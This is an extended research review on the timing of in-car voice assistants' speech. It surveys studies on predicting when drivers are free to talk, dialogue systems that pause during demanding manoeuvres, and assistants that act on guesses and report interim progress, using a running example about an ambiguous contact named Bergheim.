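Drivers often gave a reason. They were typically willing to talk while waiting at a red light or driving straight in light traffic, but not while merging, crossing a junction or trying to make sense of the directions. Someone "just waiting to turn" was usually happy to talk, but someone who couldn't find the turn was not. A few refusals had causes that a car would struggle to detect, such as police stopping someone across the street or the driver enjoying the music.

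The car's own data showed similar patterns. Drivers were more likely to say yes when the steering wheel was straight and the car was either stopped or moving at a steady speed. They were more likely to say no when braking than when accelerating, and during left turns, which often cross oncoming traffic. They also said no 33 percent of the time when they had strayed from the route, compared with 19 percent when they were on it. A wrong guess about Bergheim could therefore leave the driver less willing to talk. But these drivers were turning down information unrelated to driving, and a lost driver might welcome a question that helps correct the route.

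### Predicting the answer

An agent that always assumed the driver would say yes would have been right about 80 percent of the time, excluding the few unclear or missing answers. It would also have spoken at every bad moment, so overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a model.

Semmens and colleagues trained support vector machines, a standard method for sorting examples into two groups, on speed, steering, braking and accelerator data from the five seconds before each answer. When they set the best model to identify 80 percent of the bad moments, it left the agent free to speak at only 35 percent of the good ones. An agent that stayed silent at random 80 percent of the time would avoid as many bad moments and be free to speak at 20 percent of the good ones, so the car data help, but not much. Adding data from the next three seconds, which a real agent would have to predict, improved the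 results only somewhat.

Wu, Martelaro and colleagues (2021), in *Learning When Agents Can Talk to Drivers*, gave a neural network a much wider range of inputs, including video of the road, the driver's face and posture, and physiological measurements as well as car data. They used 1,915 samples from 46 drivers in the same project. The dataset is called INAGT, short for "Is now a good time?", and FAR-Lab offers an anonymised version to other researchers on its *Is Now a Good Time?* page.

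The network achieved an F1 score of 0.874. F1 combines precision (the share of moments the model calls good that really are good) with recall (the share of good moments it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The network's score of 0.874 is more impressive if it averages the F1 for good moments and the F1 for bad ones than if it is the F1 for good moments alone. If 80 percent of moments are good, an agent that always speaks has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1 for good moments, so its F1 for them is 0.89, slightly above the network's score. Its average would be only 0.44, because it never identifies a bad moment.

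Wu and colleagues also trained the network to avoid speaking at bad moments, even if it missed some good ones. They report that cautious models still left many opportunities to talk and that most bad moments were short. If so, an agent that holds back a question will usually not have to wait long.

### Inferring good moments from habits

In *Sensors Know When to Interrupt You in the Car*, Kim, Chun and Dey (2015) inferred that drivers were interruptible when they were already doing something else, such as eating, drinking or adjusting the radio. Their model used sensors in the car and on the driver's body to identify such moments second by second with about 94 percent accuracy.

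That figure is higher than the 80 percent from always predicting yes in the road study, but the two are not comparable, because this model predicts when people do things like reach for a drink. Semmens and colleagues point out that the drivers might not agree that these were good times to talk.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *Interrupting Drivers for Interactions*, raise further objections. Eating takes the driver's hands and eyes but little thought, whereas a conversation mostly takes thought. Drivers also eat at their own pace, while an agent sets the pace of its questions. Finally, side activities contribute to many crashes.

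Drivers often slow down or leave a larger gap to the car ahead while they do something else, such as drinking coffee. A model trained on sensor data from those moments may learn to recognise drivers who are already busy instead of the conditions that made it a reasonable time to start. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend using only data from before the activity begins.

### Testing whether the driver can cope

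Kim and colleagues measured how well drivers handled a spoken task. Each of their 29 participants drove on real roads for about an hour without extra tasks and for another hour with them. In each task, a voice asked whether the driver was willing to take part, then read out seven digits. Drivers had to repeat each digit immediately (0-back), one digit late (1-back) or two digits late (2-back). Afterwards, they rated the difficulty.

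A moment counted as good under the strictest definition if it met three conditions:

- The driver made small steering corrections no more often than on similarly shaped roads without a task.
- The driver got every digit right.
- The driver's difficulty rating was no higher than the middle of their own range.

Drivers agreed to all 1,388 tasks in the analysis, yet 449 of those moments (32 percent) failed at least one condition. One driver said afterwards, "I didn't know I had made that many errors." An agent gains little by asking permission before each question, because drivers may agree even when they can't cope, and the request itself takes attention.

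Whether a moment was good also depended on the task. On average, 88 percent of moments were good for the 0-back task, 67 percent for 1-back and 51 percent for 2-back. During lane changes, only 25 percent were good for 2-back. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which calling a contact by voice was about as demanding as 1-back, and entering an address about as demanding as 2-back. A driver might therefore be able to answer "Anna or Ben?" at a moment when "What's the address?" would be too demanding.

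The team then trained a model on data from the two seconds before each task and tested it on drivers who were not in the training data. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for good and bad moments, so it can be compared with the score for always speaking.

| Definition of a good moment | Moments that were good | Bad moments caught | Good moments kept | Model's F1 | F1 for always speaking |
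|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 89% | 88% | 96% | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Steering and correct answers | 77% | 81% | 89% | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Steering, correct answers and low difficulty | 68% | 69% | 84% | 0.74 | 0.40 |

The model does clearly better than a policy of always speaking under every definition. Hammerschmidt's news report *Designing safe context-aware AI assistants for car drivers* gives the model's accuracy as 87 percent, but that figure is its F1 score for the steering definition alone. A model for questions that need a correct answer scored 0.79.

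Steering is also a lenient test of safety. About 80 percent of the tasks included some time at a standstill, when there is little steering to correct. Earlier experiments also found that drivers under load can keep their lane well but brake late. The researchers also gave the model information that a real agent might lack, including how hard each task would be, and the manoeuvre and distance to nearby cars, which they worked out by watching video.

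### When willingness, habit and capacity disagree

An agent's decision to speak depends on whether its model was trained on drivers' answers, their performance or their habits. A driver humming along to a favourite song on an empty road may say no to a message that they could easily handle, so an agent using a model trained on answers would stay silent, while one using a model trained on performance would speak. The two agents would make the opposite choices for a confident driver about to change lanes, who may say yes and then make mistakes. An agent using a model trained on habits would treat a driver sipping coffee in a traffic jam as free to talk, although they have only one hand on the wheel.

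Wu and colleagues looked for overconfidence by having online workers rate whether each moment seemed safe. Their network predicted these ratings with an F1 of 0.891. However, the workers could not tell what a driver was thinking about, and a driver searching for a street name can look relaxed on video.

An agent should first consider whether the driver has the capacity to talk, because willingness doesn't make a dangerous moment safe. When the driver can cope, willingness is a sensible guide to whether an unprompted message will be welcome. It matters less for a clarifying question, because the driver has asked for something and the agent needs the answer to provide it.

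### The two timing errors

A wrong prediction can lead an agent to speak at a bad moment or stay silent at a good one. Designers can set how high the predicted probability of willingness must be before the agent speaks. Raising this threshold makes the first error less common and the second more common. The best threshold depends on how urgent the message is.

Suppose 100 drivers each have a message waiting, and it is a good moment to speak to 80 of them. Speaking at a bad moment does 4 units of harm. Missing a good moment does 0.2 units of harm if the message is a service reminder, 1 if it is a change to a meeting, and 3 if it is a question about an approaching fork. A cautious model with the same error rates as the one Semmens and colleagues built would speak at 4 of the 20 bad moments and miss 52 of the 80 good ones.

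| Message | Total harm if the agent always speaks | With the cautious model | If it never speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service reminder | 80 | 26.4 | 16 |
| Change to a meeting | 80 | 68 | 80 |
| Question about the fork | 80 | 172 | 240 |

The cautious model is the best choice only for the change to a meeting. The agent does better to drop the service reminder, and to ask about the fork without consulting the model. A more accurate model would help in more cases. With the error rates that Kim and colleagues achieved under their strictest definition, the totals would be 38 for the meeting and 64 for the fork, each the lowest in its row.

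For a single driver, the threshold works like LookOut's for a system that cannot ask. If p is the probability that the moment is bad and m is the harm from missing a good one, the agent should speak when:

p < m / (m + 4)

The limit is about 5 percent for the service reminder, 20 percent for the meeting and 43 percent for the fork. An agent that uses one threshold for everything will speak too often about reminders or too rarely about forks.

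This calculation treats silence at a bad moment as harmless. But if the routes are about to split, the harm of silence is 3 whether or not the driver is busy, because the agent then has to guess. Speaking is better when its expected harm, 4p, is less than 3, so the limit rises to 75 percent. If there is time to try again, missing a good moment does less harm and the limit should be lower. Under bounded deferral, the limit would rise as the deadline approached. Silence can also do other harm. Cockram and colleagues found that drivers became sleepier when nobody talked to them.

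### What current cars can sense

Most cars already measure speed, steering and braking, and share the data over an internal network. A navigation system can add information about upcoming junctions and whether the driver has left the route. Newer cars increasingly have a camera pointed at the driver.

All new cars and vans in the EU have had to include an advanced driver distraction warning since 7 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). The Commission's delegated regulation of July 2023, which also covers buses and lorries, had already applied the requirement to new vehicle types from 7 July 2024. Cars already on the road don't need one. An infrared camera follows the driver's head and eye movements (Autotouring, 2026). The camera sits behind the steering wheel, according to the French government site Service-Public (2026), and the rules for alerts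 depend on the car's speed.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) summarises a proposed UN regulation, based on the EU rules, that describes these systems as detecting when a driver's visual focus has been off the driving task for too long. Like other eye tracking, they can miss a driver whose mind is elsewhere, so the absence of a warning is weak evidence that the driver is free to talk. An agent would still have good reason to stay quiet while a warning is sounding.

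Raw data on gaze and head position could be more useful than the warning. *Non-Emergency Notification Timing for Drivers Doing Non-Driving-Related Tasks in Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Gupta and Martelaro, 2025) repeated the "good time" method in a simulated self-driving car. The 22 participants played games, watched videos or read, and called 63 percent of 700 moments good. Gaze and head position were crucial to the resulting model's predictions. But those signals mostly showed how absorbed people were in a tablet, and someone who is driving looks at the road in both good and bad moments.

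Better sensing also means closer surveillance. *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* (The Next Web, 2026) calls the camera the most contentious part of the EU rules. *ProVoice* (Susak, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma for assistants that speak first, which need to monitor drivers to find a good moment but put their privacy at risk by doing so.

### Passing the signals to a language model

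Researchers have begun to connect such sensors to language-model assistants. *A holistic perception system of internal and external monitoring* (2025) describes a system that runs a small version of Meta's Llama model inside the vehicle. A camera tracks the driver's activity and facial expression, while a microphone listens for sounds such as horns. The system takes a majority vote over recent readings to filter out brief errors. When it detects a major change, it writes a short prompt about the situation, which the language model turns into a spoken reply.

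In *Driver Assistant*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe an assistant for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. It persuades drivers to pay more attention when road conditions call for it. The researchers report that it kept drivers attentive with less cognitive load.

In both designs, a change in the driver or the road prompts the assistant to speak. An agent with a question about Bergheim would often need to wait at such moments, such as when a horn sounds or the road becomes difficult. The same sensors could serve both purposes, but good results from warning drivers don't show that an assistant can tell when to hold back a question.

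*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) compared two versions of an in-car agent, neither of which used a language model. In virtual reality, 41 people rode as passengers in a self-driving car while they watched the road or used a phone. One version announced every event immediately. The other spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or said nothing, depending on the event's importance and what the passenger was doing. Passengers found the selective version less disruptive and its timing more appropriate, but they did not trust it more.

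The researchers chose the right response to each of the six situations in advance and told passengers what to do, so the agent never had to work out whether someone was busy. An in-car agent would have to infer from its sensors whether the driver was busy, and if it always waited 20 seconds, the driver could pass the point where the routes to the two Bergheims split.

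## Dialogue systems that pause when driving gets hard

An agent can start speaking at a good moment and still be mid-sentence when a lorry pulls out ahead. A passenger would often stop talking. Several research groups have studied how passengers do this and built in-car systems that try to imitate them.

In *Reducing cognitive load in in-vehicle dialogue system interaction*, Lundholm Fors and Villing (2011) analysed conversations between drivers and passengers. When the driver was under high cognitive load, the passengers left longer pauses. Both people also tried not to change the subject between a question and its answer. Lundholm Fors and Villing suggest that dialogue systems do the same. An agent that has just asked "Which Bergheim?" should therefore wait for the driver's reply before announcing a text message.

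Designers often model their systems on passengers because they expect talking with a passenger to be safer than talking on the phone, but the evidence for this is mixed. Caird and colleagues combined 93 studies and found that both kinds of conversation slowed drivers' reactions by similar amounts. Passengers may adapt too late or too little when driving gets hard, so a system that copies them still needs testing.

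### Telling a hard road from a hard question

Pausing helps a driver who is struggling with the road. If the question itself is hard, the agent would do better to rephrase it, since the driver would face the same question after a pause. Villing (2009), in *Dialogue behaviour under high cognitive load*, uses recordings from the Swedish DICO project to propose rules for telling these cases apart. Eight people drove in pairs and interviewed each other. The passenger also gave directions, so both had to keep switching between the interview and the route. Drivers pressed a button whenever a device on their wrist buzzed, much as in the DRT, and a second system estimated load from their steering and braking.

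An ordinary car has no buzzer, so Villing suggests analysing the driver's speech instead. Drivers under load tend to drop words and may suddenly start talking to other road users. The system would combine these signs with others from the driving itself.

| Signs of load in speech | Signs of load in driving | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The road |
| Yes | No | The conversation |
| No, although the driver is talking | Yes | False alarm |
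| Driver is silent | Yes | Possibly the road |

The recordings give the scheme some support. Drivers paused longest when both the buzzer test and their driving indicated high load. Remarks about traffic were also common then and almost never coincided with load from the conversation alone. If a driver answers "Which Bergheim?" with "Oh, come on, move over", the agent should probably wait instead of repeating the question. But the study had only eight participants, and Villing did not check whether a second person would label the recordings the same way. The buzzer also stood in for the speech analysis, so the study does not show how well a program could detect load from speech.

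A project report published by Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, describes a working system that reduces dialogue according to how the person is driving. The system also asks fewer repetitive questions, which made exchanges shorter and more pleasant in the project's user study. The patent *Reducing driver distraction in spoken dialogue* describes a system that learns its rules from past dialogues, each given a penalty for how much it distracted the driver. The resulting policy can include pausing the conversation, suggesting a pause or ending it. Someone still has to set the size of the penalty, as with LookOut's utilities.

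### How people stop and pick up again

An agent that pauses also has to decide where to stop. Edlund, Edelstam and Gustafson (2014), in *Human pause and resume behaviours for unobtrusive humanlike in-car spoken dialogue systems*, studied this for the EU project Get Home Safe. One man read short texts about Paris, Stockholm and Tokyo to 16 listeners, one at a time, from a separate room. At random moments a coloured circle appeared in front of him or the listener, and he had to stop. Sometimes he could resume as soon as the circle vanished, and at other times he first had to read out eight digits for the listener to repeat.

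The speaker usually fell silent within 300 to 700 milliseconds when a listener interrupted him mid-phrase. Near the end of a phrase he often took longer, apparently because he finished the phrase first. Edlund and colleagues recommend that a system stop within 300 to 500 milliseconds, unless it has less than about 700 milliseconds of speech left.

After a short interruption, the man usually went straight back to the text. After a long one, he tended to say "eh" or "em" and then repeat the whole interrupted sentence. The "eh" may only show that he was looking for his place on the page. His habits are a plausible model for an agent's voice, but they may not be typical of passengers, because nobody was driving and every pause came from him.

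Villing (2010) reports in *Now, where was I?* that drivers and passengers in the DICO recordings did something similar. After interruptions of four turns or fewer, they were twice as likely to carry on without repeating anything as to repeat some of the earlier words. They almost always repeated something after interruptions of ten turns or more. After 13 turns about directions, one passenger returned to a conversation about favourite bands with the single word "Wolfmother".

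Villing therefore recommends that the system repeat only a keyword or two after a long break. For a question about Bergheim, "Bergheim: Anna or Ben?" would probably be enough. Edlund and colleagues would have the system repeat its last sentence, which is easier to program but gives the driver more to listen to.

The passengers in these recordings never went back to the interview while the driver was busy. Villing concludes that when load is high, a system should leave it to the driver to resume. Directions are an exception, because a driver coming up to a crossing may need them most then. A question about Bergheim can wait unless the routes are about to split, which makes it as urgent as a direction.

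### Warning callers or putting them on hold

Iqbal, Horvitz and colleagues tested interruptions during phone calls in *Hang on a Sec!* (2011). In each of 18 pairs, one person drove a simulator while the other asked everyday questions over a speakerphone, such as "Name the last movie you saw". Shortly before a turn, a construction site or another demanding stretch, both people heard either "Focus needed" or a more specific message, such as "Turn ahead". In half of these trials, the system then put the call on hold until the stretch was over. An experimenter who could see the simulated road triggered each message, either immediately or once the driver had finished answering.

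| On demanding stretches | Turning errors per minute | Collisions per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Driving without a call | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Call without messages | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Call with messages | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Messages, call continues | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Messages, call on hold | 0.15 | 0.27 |

The messages greatly reduced turning errors, but the differences in collisions were not statistically significant. Drivers who heard messages during a call made fewer turning errors than drivers with no call. Less distraction from the call can't explain that, so the messages must have helped by warning drivers of the turn. The specific messages led to half as many turning errors as "Focus needed". The experiment is therefore better evidence for warnings than for pauses.

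Putting calls on hold brought no significant benefit over letting them continue. One likely reason is that the callers had heard the warning too. Even when the call continued, the pairs got through only 5.9 questions a minute on the difficult stretches, compared with 7.6 when there were no messages. People who know that the road is about to get difficult may slow the conversation enough by themselves, but a designer would have to program an agent to do so.

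Being on hold also had drawbacks. Participants rated those trials as harder, and one driver said that the silence "makes me wonder what happened". Drivers strayed off their path more often when a hold followed a longer message than when it followed a short one. Even so, drivers most liked a short message at a gap in the conversation, followed by a hold. Seventeen of the 18 wanted such a system at least occasionally. The callers were less keen, and one "hated" being put on hold. Iqbal and colleagues counted how many questions the pairs answered but did not test what anyone remembered.

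Fredriksson and colleagues list Edlund, Oertel and Gustafson's (2012) work in the Get Home Safe project among the early prototypes, describing it as an attempt to negotiate the timing of dialogue according to the driver's load. They write that these prototypes typically relied on a human operator and lacked a live traffic model good enough to guide the conversation.

### Speech that stops for a lane change

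Kousidis, Kennington and colleagues (2014), in *Situationally Aware In-Car Information Presentation Using Incremental Speech Generation*, automated the pause and also tested drivers' memory. Seventeen people drove for about 30 minutes along a straight, five-lane road in a simulator. Occasionally, a green light above the road signalled them to move to another lane, speed up to 60 km/h and then return. Meanwhile, a voice read out calendar entries that each gave a day, time, activity, place and companion. A few seconds after each entry, drivers had to say whether a detail such as "Friday" was right.

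In one version, the voice kept talking through the lane change. In the other, it stopped as soon as the green light came into view and, once the car was back in the middle lane, started again from the beginning of the phrase it had broken off.

| Condition | Lane changes completed | Memory questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Voice talks through the lane change | 91.7% | 84.3% |
| Voice pauses | 94.8% | 90.7% |
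| Lane change or calendar entry alone | 94.6% | 93.9% |

When the voice paused, people drove as well as they did in silence and remembered nearly as much as when they had no lane change to make. The memory result is more impressive because most questions concerned the day or the time, which drivers usually heard before the interruption. But the voice repeated a few words when it resumed, which may have helped.

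The driving result is based on few failed lane changes, 15 out of 180 with continuous speech and 9 out of 174 with the pause. Kousidis and colleagues found a statistically significant effect with a model that accounts for differences between drivers, but a simple comparison of the two totals does not rule out chance. Their system also got the exact start and end times of each lane change from the simulator. A real car would have to infer these from its sensors, and models that predict when drivers are free to talk still make many mistakes.

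Only 3 of the 17 participants preferred the pausing version, while 9 preferred the voice that kept talking. One complaint was that they couldn't control when the speech stopped and started. The follow-up, *A Multimodal In-Car Dialogue System That Tracks The Driver's Attention* (Kousidis, Kennington and colleagues, 2014), let drivers restart the speech by nodding or by saying "okay" or "weiter" (German for "continue"). If they did neither, it resumed by itself as before.

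Nine of the ten participants preferred having this control. They restarted the speech themselves 56 percent of the time, mostly by voice. Memory errors (13.1 percent with the control, 12.4 percent without) and failed lane changes (11.6 percent with, 13.9 percent without) did not differ significantly. Ten people are too few to show that the control is harmless, but the result suggests that the earlier participants objected more to having no say in the pause than to the pause itself. An agent that breaks off a question about Bergheim could also wait for the driver to say "okay" before resuming, as long as it has a time limit in case the routes are about to split.

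### The KTH and Nagoon platform

Fredriksson and colleagues at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and the company Nagoon have built a platform for testing such behaviour in more realistic traffic. It connects the driving simulator CARLA to a program that continuously models the scene from a road map and the vehicles' positions. The program reports events such as an approaching junction or a car preparing to overtake, which can start, suspend or resume a topic. The platform treats a conversation as a series of open issues, each linked to a situation on the road, so it tracks what the driver and agent have yet to settle.

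For now, a human operator plays the agent. The operator sees the same events and chooses what the agent says, so researchers can test a rule for pausing before anyone has automated it. But different operators may apply the same rule differently.

The team's first trial kept the conversation at a fixed level throughout each drive, so it did not test pausing. Ten students each drove for about ten minutes at each of four levels: silence, simple questions about things like their name or preferences, questions that required memory, and mental arithmetic with logic problems. They had no collisions in silence but averaged 2.3 per drive at the hardest level, where they also missed far more DRT signals and rated mental demand 136 percent higher.

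These figures are weak evidence about ordinary assistants, mainly because no assistant requires a driver to do arithmetic for ten minutes. All the participants were technical-university students aged 20 to 25. An average of 2.3 collisions among ten people makes 23 in total, and two or three careless drivers could account for most of them. The simulator's stiff steering may also have made it harder to stay in lane.

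Fredriksson and colleagues interpret the sharp rise in collisions as tentative evidence of a "vanishing point of attention", a threshold beyond which driving suddenly collapses. The design can't establish such a threshold, because the four levels differ in kind and have no common scale of difficulty. The jump at the last level may only mean that arithmetic is much harder than remembering a speed limit. A better test would vary the difficulty of one kind of question in small steps. The researchers present the trial mainly as a check that the platform can detect the effects of conversation. They add that in preliminary trials it seemed to help when the operator paused on demanding stretches, but they have yet to test this systematically.

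### Wording the question

The two easier levels are closer to what an assistant might ask. People can give their own name or a preference almost without thinking, but they have to search their memory to report the last speed limit. Collisions, lane departures and speeding increased with the complexity of the conversation.

*Cars, Calls, and Cognition* (Iqbal, Ju and Horvitz, 2010) describes a simulator study with 18 drivers that varied the type of conversation and the difficulty of the road. Questions that made drivers search their memory harmed driving more than giving directions did. The researchers' explanation is that people can give directions in small pieces, between the demands of the road, while a memory search is harder to divide.

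None of these studies tested yes-or-no questions, but the findings suggest that they should be easier than open questions. To answer "Do you mean Anna?", the driver only has to recognise whether the name is right, whereas answering "What's the address?" requires recalling a street and a number.

The disadvantage of yes-or-no questions is that the agent may have to ask several. With two Bergheims in the contact list, either answer to the first question identifies the right one. With five who are equally likely, going through them one by one takes 2.8 questions on average, and an open question such as "Which one?" may be less work. If one of the five has a probability of 80 percent and the others 5 percent each, the average falls to 1.45. An agent should therefore use yes-or-no questions when there are few possible readings or one is much more likely than the rest. It can also switch to a yes-or-no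 question when a driver hesitates on an empty road, which in Villing's scheme is a sign that the original question is too hard.

### The European Statement of Principles

The European Commission's *safe and efficient in-vehicle information and communication systems* (2008) contains the European Statement of Principles, voluntary design guidelines for devices that people use while driving. One of its goals is to keep the attention a device demands compatible with the demands of the road. Drivers should therefore be able to choose whether, when and how to interact, and to anticipate how much attention an interaction will take.

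Drivers should also control the pace of an interaction and be able to resume it after an interruption. The Statement advises against text that scrolls by itself, because the driver can't control its speed, but allows lists that the driver scrolls, because the driver can stop and return to them. If a device needs time to process a request, it should show that it has received the request. Otherwise the driver may repeat the request or pay less attention to the road while wondering what happened.

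However, the Statement is still in force and does not cover voice-controlled systems, which the Commission left out in 2008 because it judged that there was too little research on them. The omission matters, as Monk and colleagues found that Gemini Live put about as much load on drivers as a hands-free call.

Of these principles, current assistants best satisfy choice. Drivers normally start the conversation and can ignore a question. A chatbot also keeps the text of a conversation while it is open, so a driver can usually return to an earlier point by mentioning it. Research prototypes can go further. The agent in the simulator study by Bond and colleagues mostly stayed silent until the driver called it.

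Assistants do worse on pace and predictability. A driver who says "Take me to Bergheim" can't tell whether the reply will be a route, an easy question or a long list. Commercial agents take little account of the traffic, as Fredriksson and colleagues point out, so the driver has to do all the adapting. In the study by Cockram and colleagues, participants who talked to Zoe wanted an agent to adjust to their workload. A designer could move closer to the Statement by having the assistant first say how big a request is ("One quick question about Bergheim") and then letting the driver decide when to hear it.

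### What an unfinished exchange costs

When the agent pauses, the driver may keep thinking about what it was saying. Someone who has heard "Do you mean Anna or" may try to remember the name, guess the rest or wonder whether the system has failed. In the follow-up by Kousidis and colleagues, memory errors rose from 8 percent when speech resumed after about seven seconds to 22 percent after about ten. The longer silences often followed a failed lane change or a command that the system had misheard, so the silence may not be the only cause. Still, half a sentence is probably harder to remember after ten seconds than after two.

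This makes pausing more useful for long messages than for short questions. If an agent stops halfway through a 20-second list of restaurants, it spares the driver ten seconds of speech at a bad moment. But if it stops one second into a two-second question about Bergheim and later repeats the question in full, the driver hears three seconds of speech instead of two and has an unfinished sentence to think about in between. The agent would do better to hold back the whole question unless the driver has time to hear it and answer before the junction.

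Sometimes the road gets difficult just after the agent asks a question. The driver then has an unanswered question in mind, and repeating it would add to the load. The agent can wait silently and keep the question open, as Villing recommends in advising that systems store their last few utterances. If the driver says only "Anna" half a minute later, the agent can still connect the name to Bergheim.

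## In-car assistants that act first and report back

An agent can act on its guess instead of leaving a question open. It tells the driver what it is doing and relies on the driver to object if the guess is wrong. This suits assistants built on language models, which can handle requests with several steps, such as finding a contact, looking up an address in an email and planning a charging stop. Any of these steps may involve a guess, and asking about each one would take far more attention than a single question such as "Which Bergheim?"

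In *What Are You Doing?* (2026), Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues tested how much an in-car assistant should say while it works. Three of the six researchers work at BMW.

### Silence or running reports

The 45 participants sat in a full-size model of a car and read requests aloud from a screen. In the shorter task, they asked for a route to work with a stop at a McDonald's, which took the assistant three steps and 26 seconds. In the longer one, they asked to go to "Mr. Bergheim", who had emailed his address, and to stop at a fast charger if the battery would drop below 10 percent. That took six steps and 45 seconds.

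One version of the assistant made a clicking sound, displayed a message that it was planning, then stayed silent until it had the final result. The other spoke every five seconds, describing what it was about to do or had just found, and showed the same updates on the centre screen. About ten seconds into the longer task, it said, "I have found Lukas Bergheim in your contacts." It then gave his address, checked the battery, found a charger and ended with a summary. Both versions took the same amount of time.

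Every participant tried both versions on both tasks, once with nothing else to do and once while keeping a simulated car in its lane. They rated the assistant's speed after each of the eight trials, their task load and experience after every two trials, and their trust after every four. The table compares the reporting version with the silent one. A standardised difference divides the average difference by a measure of how much the scores vary, so ratings on different scales can be compared.

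| Rating | Standardised difference | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived speed (1 to 7) | 1.01 | 1.2 points higher |
| User experience (−3 to 3) | 0.54 | 0.4 to 0.7 points higher on its three parts |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 0.38 | 0.3 points higher |
| Task load (0 to 100) | −0.26 | 4.4 points lower |

The effect on perceived speed was large and appeared in every combination of task length and setting. With the silent version, the average rating fell from 4.10 on the shorter task to 3.62 on the longer one, but with reports it fell only from 5.19 to 4.97. The effects on trust and load are much less certain. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 0.01 to 0.60 points for trust and 0.35 to 8.5 points for load, so either effect could be close to zero.

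### Why more speech felt easier

Kirmayr and colleagues expected the reports to increase task load, because participants had to listen to the assistant more often. They measured load with three of the six NASA-TLX scales: mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Only frustration fell significantly, by about six points. Participants probably felt less load because the wait annoyed them less. The ratings don't show that listening to the reports took less thought than waiting in silence.

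A long silence leaves people unsure whether the assistant has understood them or stopped working. The silent version also delivered the name, address, charging stop and journey time in one 12-second message at the end. Participants said in interviews small updates were easier to follow. One called the long message a "complete dump" that was harder to absorb, even though it contained the same information.

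We can't tell whether participants were less frustrated because they learned that the assistant had found Lukas Bergheim or because they heard anything at all. Testing this would have required a third version that gave only simple signs of progress, such as "working on it". The researchers left that version out because earlier studies had already shown that such signs make a wait feel shorter. They argue from other research that people also need evidence that the assistant has understood them.

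### What the ratings leave out

The car never moved, its steering wheel didn't work, and participants kept their lane by clicking a mouse. They had no traffic or junctions to deal with. The lane-keeping task did not significantly raise the load ratings (p = 0.053), so it was probably much less demanding than driving in a city.

Kirmayr and colleagues used ratings for all four outcomes. They did not include lane-keeping performance as an outcome, use the DRT or record where people looked. In the Gemini Live study, drivers' ratings did not reflect the extra load of talking. A silent wait could therefore feel worse and still leave more attention for the road.

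The timing of the reports makes this a real possibility. In the longer task, the silent version left the driver alone for about half a minute, while the reporting version never paused for more than a few seconds. If some load lingers after each exchange, as Strayer and colleagues found, a driver who hears an update every five seconds cannot recover until the task is over. The researchers fixed this interval to match their working prototype's average time per step, and did not test updates that adapt to road conditions.

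The participants all came from one car company. The assistant followed a script in which it never made a mistake, so the higher trust ratings may not apply to an assistant that does.

### Correction in place of a question

When an agent has guessed, an interim report is useful mainly because it lets the driver correct a wrong guess early. With the silent version, the driver would not hear the name Lukas Bergheim until at least 33 seconds after the request, about 23 seconds later than with the reporting version. A driver who hears the name sooner and meant someone else can say "No, Anna" before the agent looks up the wrong address or plans a charging stop on the wrong route. If the guess is right, the driver doesn't have to say anything.

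The agent's report has to include something the driver can check. "I have found Lukas Bergheim" adds a first name that the request left out, whereas "Starting the route to Bergheim" would sound right whichever Bergheim the agent had chosen. The agent also has to pause after the name and be able to stop and change its plan if the driver objects.

Kirmayr and colleagues did not test any of this. Their participants read out requests that the researchers had written, so they had no particular Bergheim in mind, and the assistant never picked the wrong one. Older telephone systems provide better evidence because they often misrecognized what callers said and had to confirm it with them.

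*Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 2001) studied two Dutch systems for train times. A system could check a detail directly ("So you want to travel to Amsterdam?") or mention it in its next question ("When do you want to travel to Amsterdam?"), which is called implicit confirmation. When the detail was wrong, callers used an average of 3.4 words to reply to a direct question and 7.1 to reply to an implicit confirmation. With implicit confirmation, they had to reject a detail the system had assumed while asking about something else. An interim report should be easier to correct because it doesn't ask anything, but correcting it with "No, Anna" still interrupts the agent and may take more effort than answering "Anna or Lukas?"

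Callers also leave many errors uncorrected. *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces* (Bohus, 2007) analysed 449 calls to a system for booking meeting rooms at Carnegie Mellon University.

| How the system checked a wrong detail | Wrong details | Not corrected at once |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question ("Did you say 10 a.m.?") | 279 | 10% |
| Implicit confirmation ("Starting at 2 p.m. ... until what time?") | 229 | 52% |

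Many of the uncorrected errors were harmless. If the system mistakenly registered a request for a whiteboard, the caller could ignore the error and still get a suitable room. Callers at first let 118 errors pass after an implicit confirmation. They later corrected 49 of these, 47 of which affected whether they got the right booking, but they never corrected another 14 that also affected it.

Most drivers would probably correct a wrong destination eventually, because it matters. But a correction is much less useful once the routes have split. In the earlier example with easily corrected guesses, waiting to ask became the better choice when drivers caught only half of the wrong routes. The callers, who were not driving, caught about half of the errors at once.

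### When the driver doesn't notice

A busy driver may not hear the report. Raveh and Lavie (2014), in *Load-induced inattentional deafness*, had people search for a shape or letter on a screen while listening for a tone. When the visual search was harder, they were worse at detecting the tone, even though it came on half of the trials and they were expecting it. *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness* describes an air traffic control task in which people missed sounds more because of mental work, such as calculating headings, than because of how much there was to see. A driver choosing a lane at an unfamiliar junction has a lot to see and a lot to work out. Drivers may be less likely to miss a spoken report than a tone, because it lasts longer and answers their request, but they could easily miss an important word in it.

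A driver who doesn't respond to an agent's report may agree with it or may not have been listening. An unanswered question doesn't create this ambiguity, because the agent clearly still lacks the answer. An agent that treats silence as approval will be most confident in its guesses when the driver is least able to object.

The agent could instead treat silence as weak evidence of agreement when the road is demanding, and repeat the name once the road is quieter. The reporting version in the BMW-led study similarly repeated Lukas Bergheim's name in its closing summary, but at a fixed time, regardless of traffic. It also displayed its updates, which gives drivers a second chance to notice a mistake but requires them to look away from the road. Neither repeating the name nor displaying it helps if the agent has already sent a message to the wrong person.

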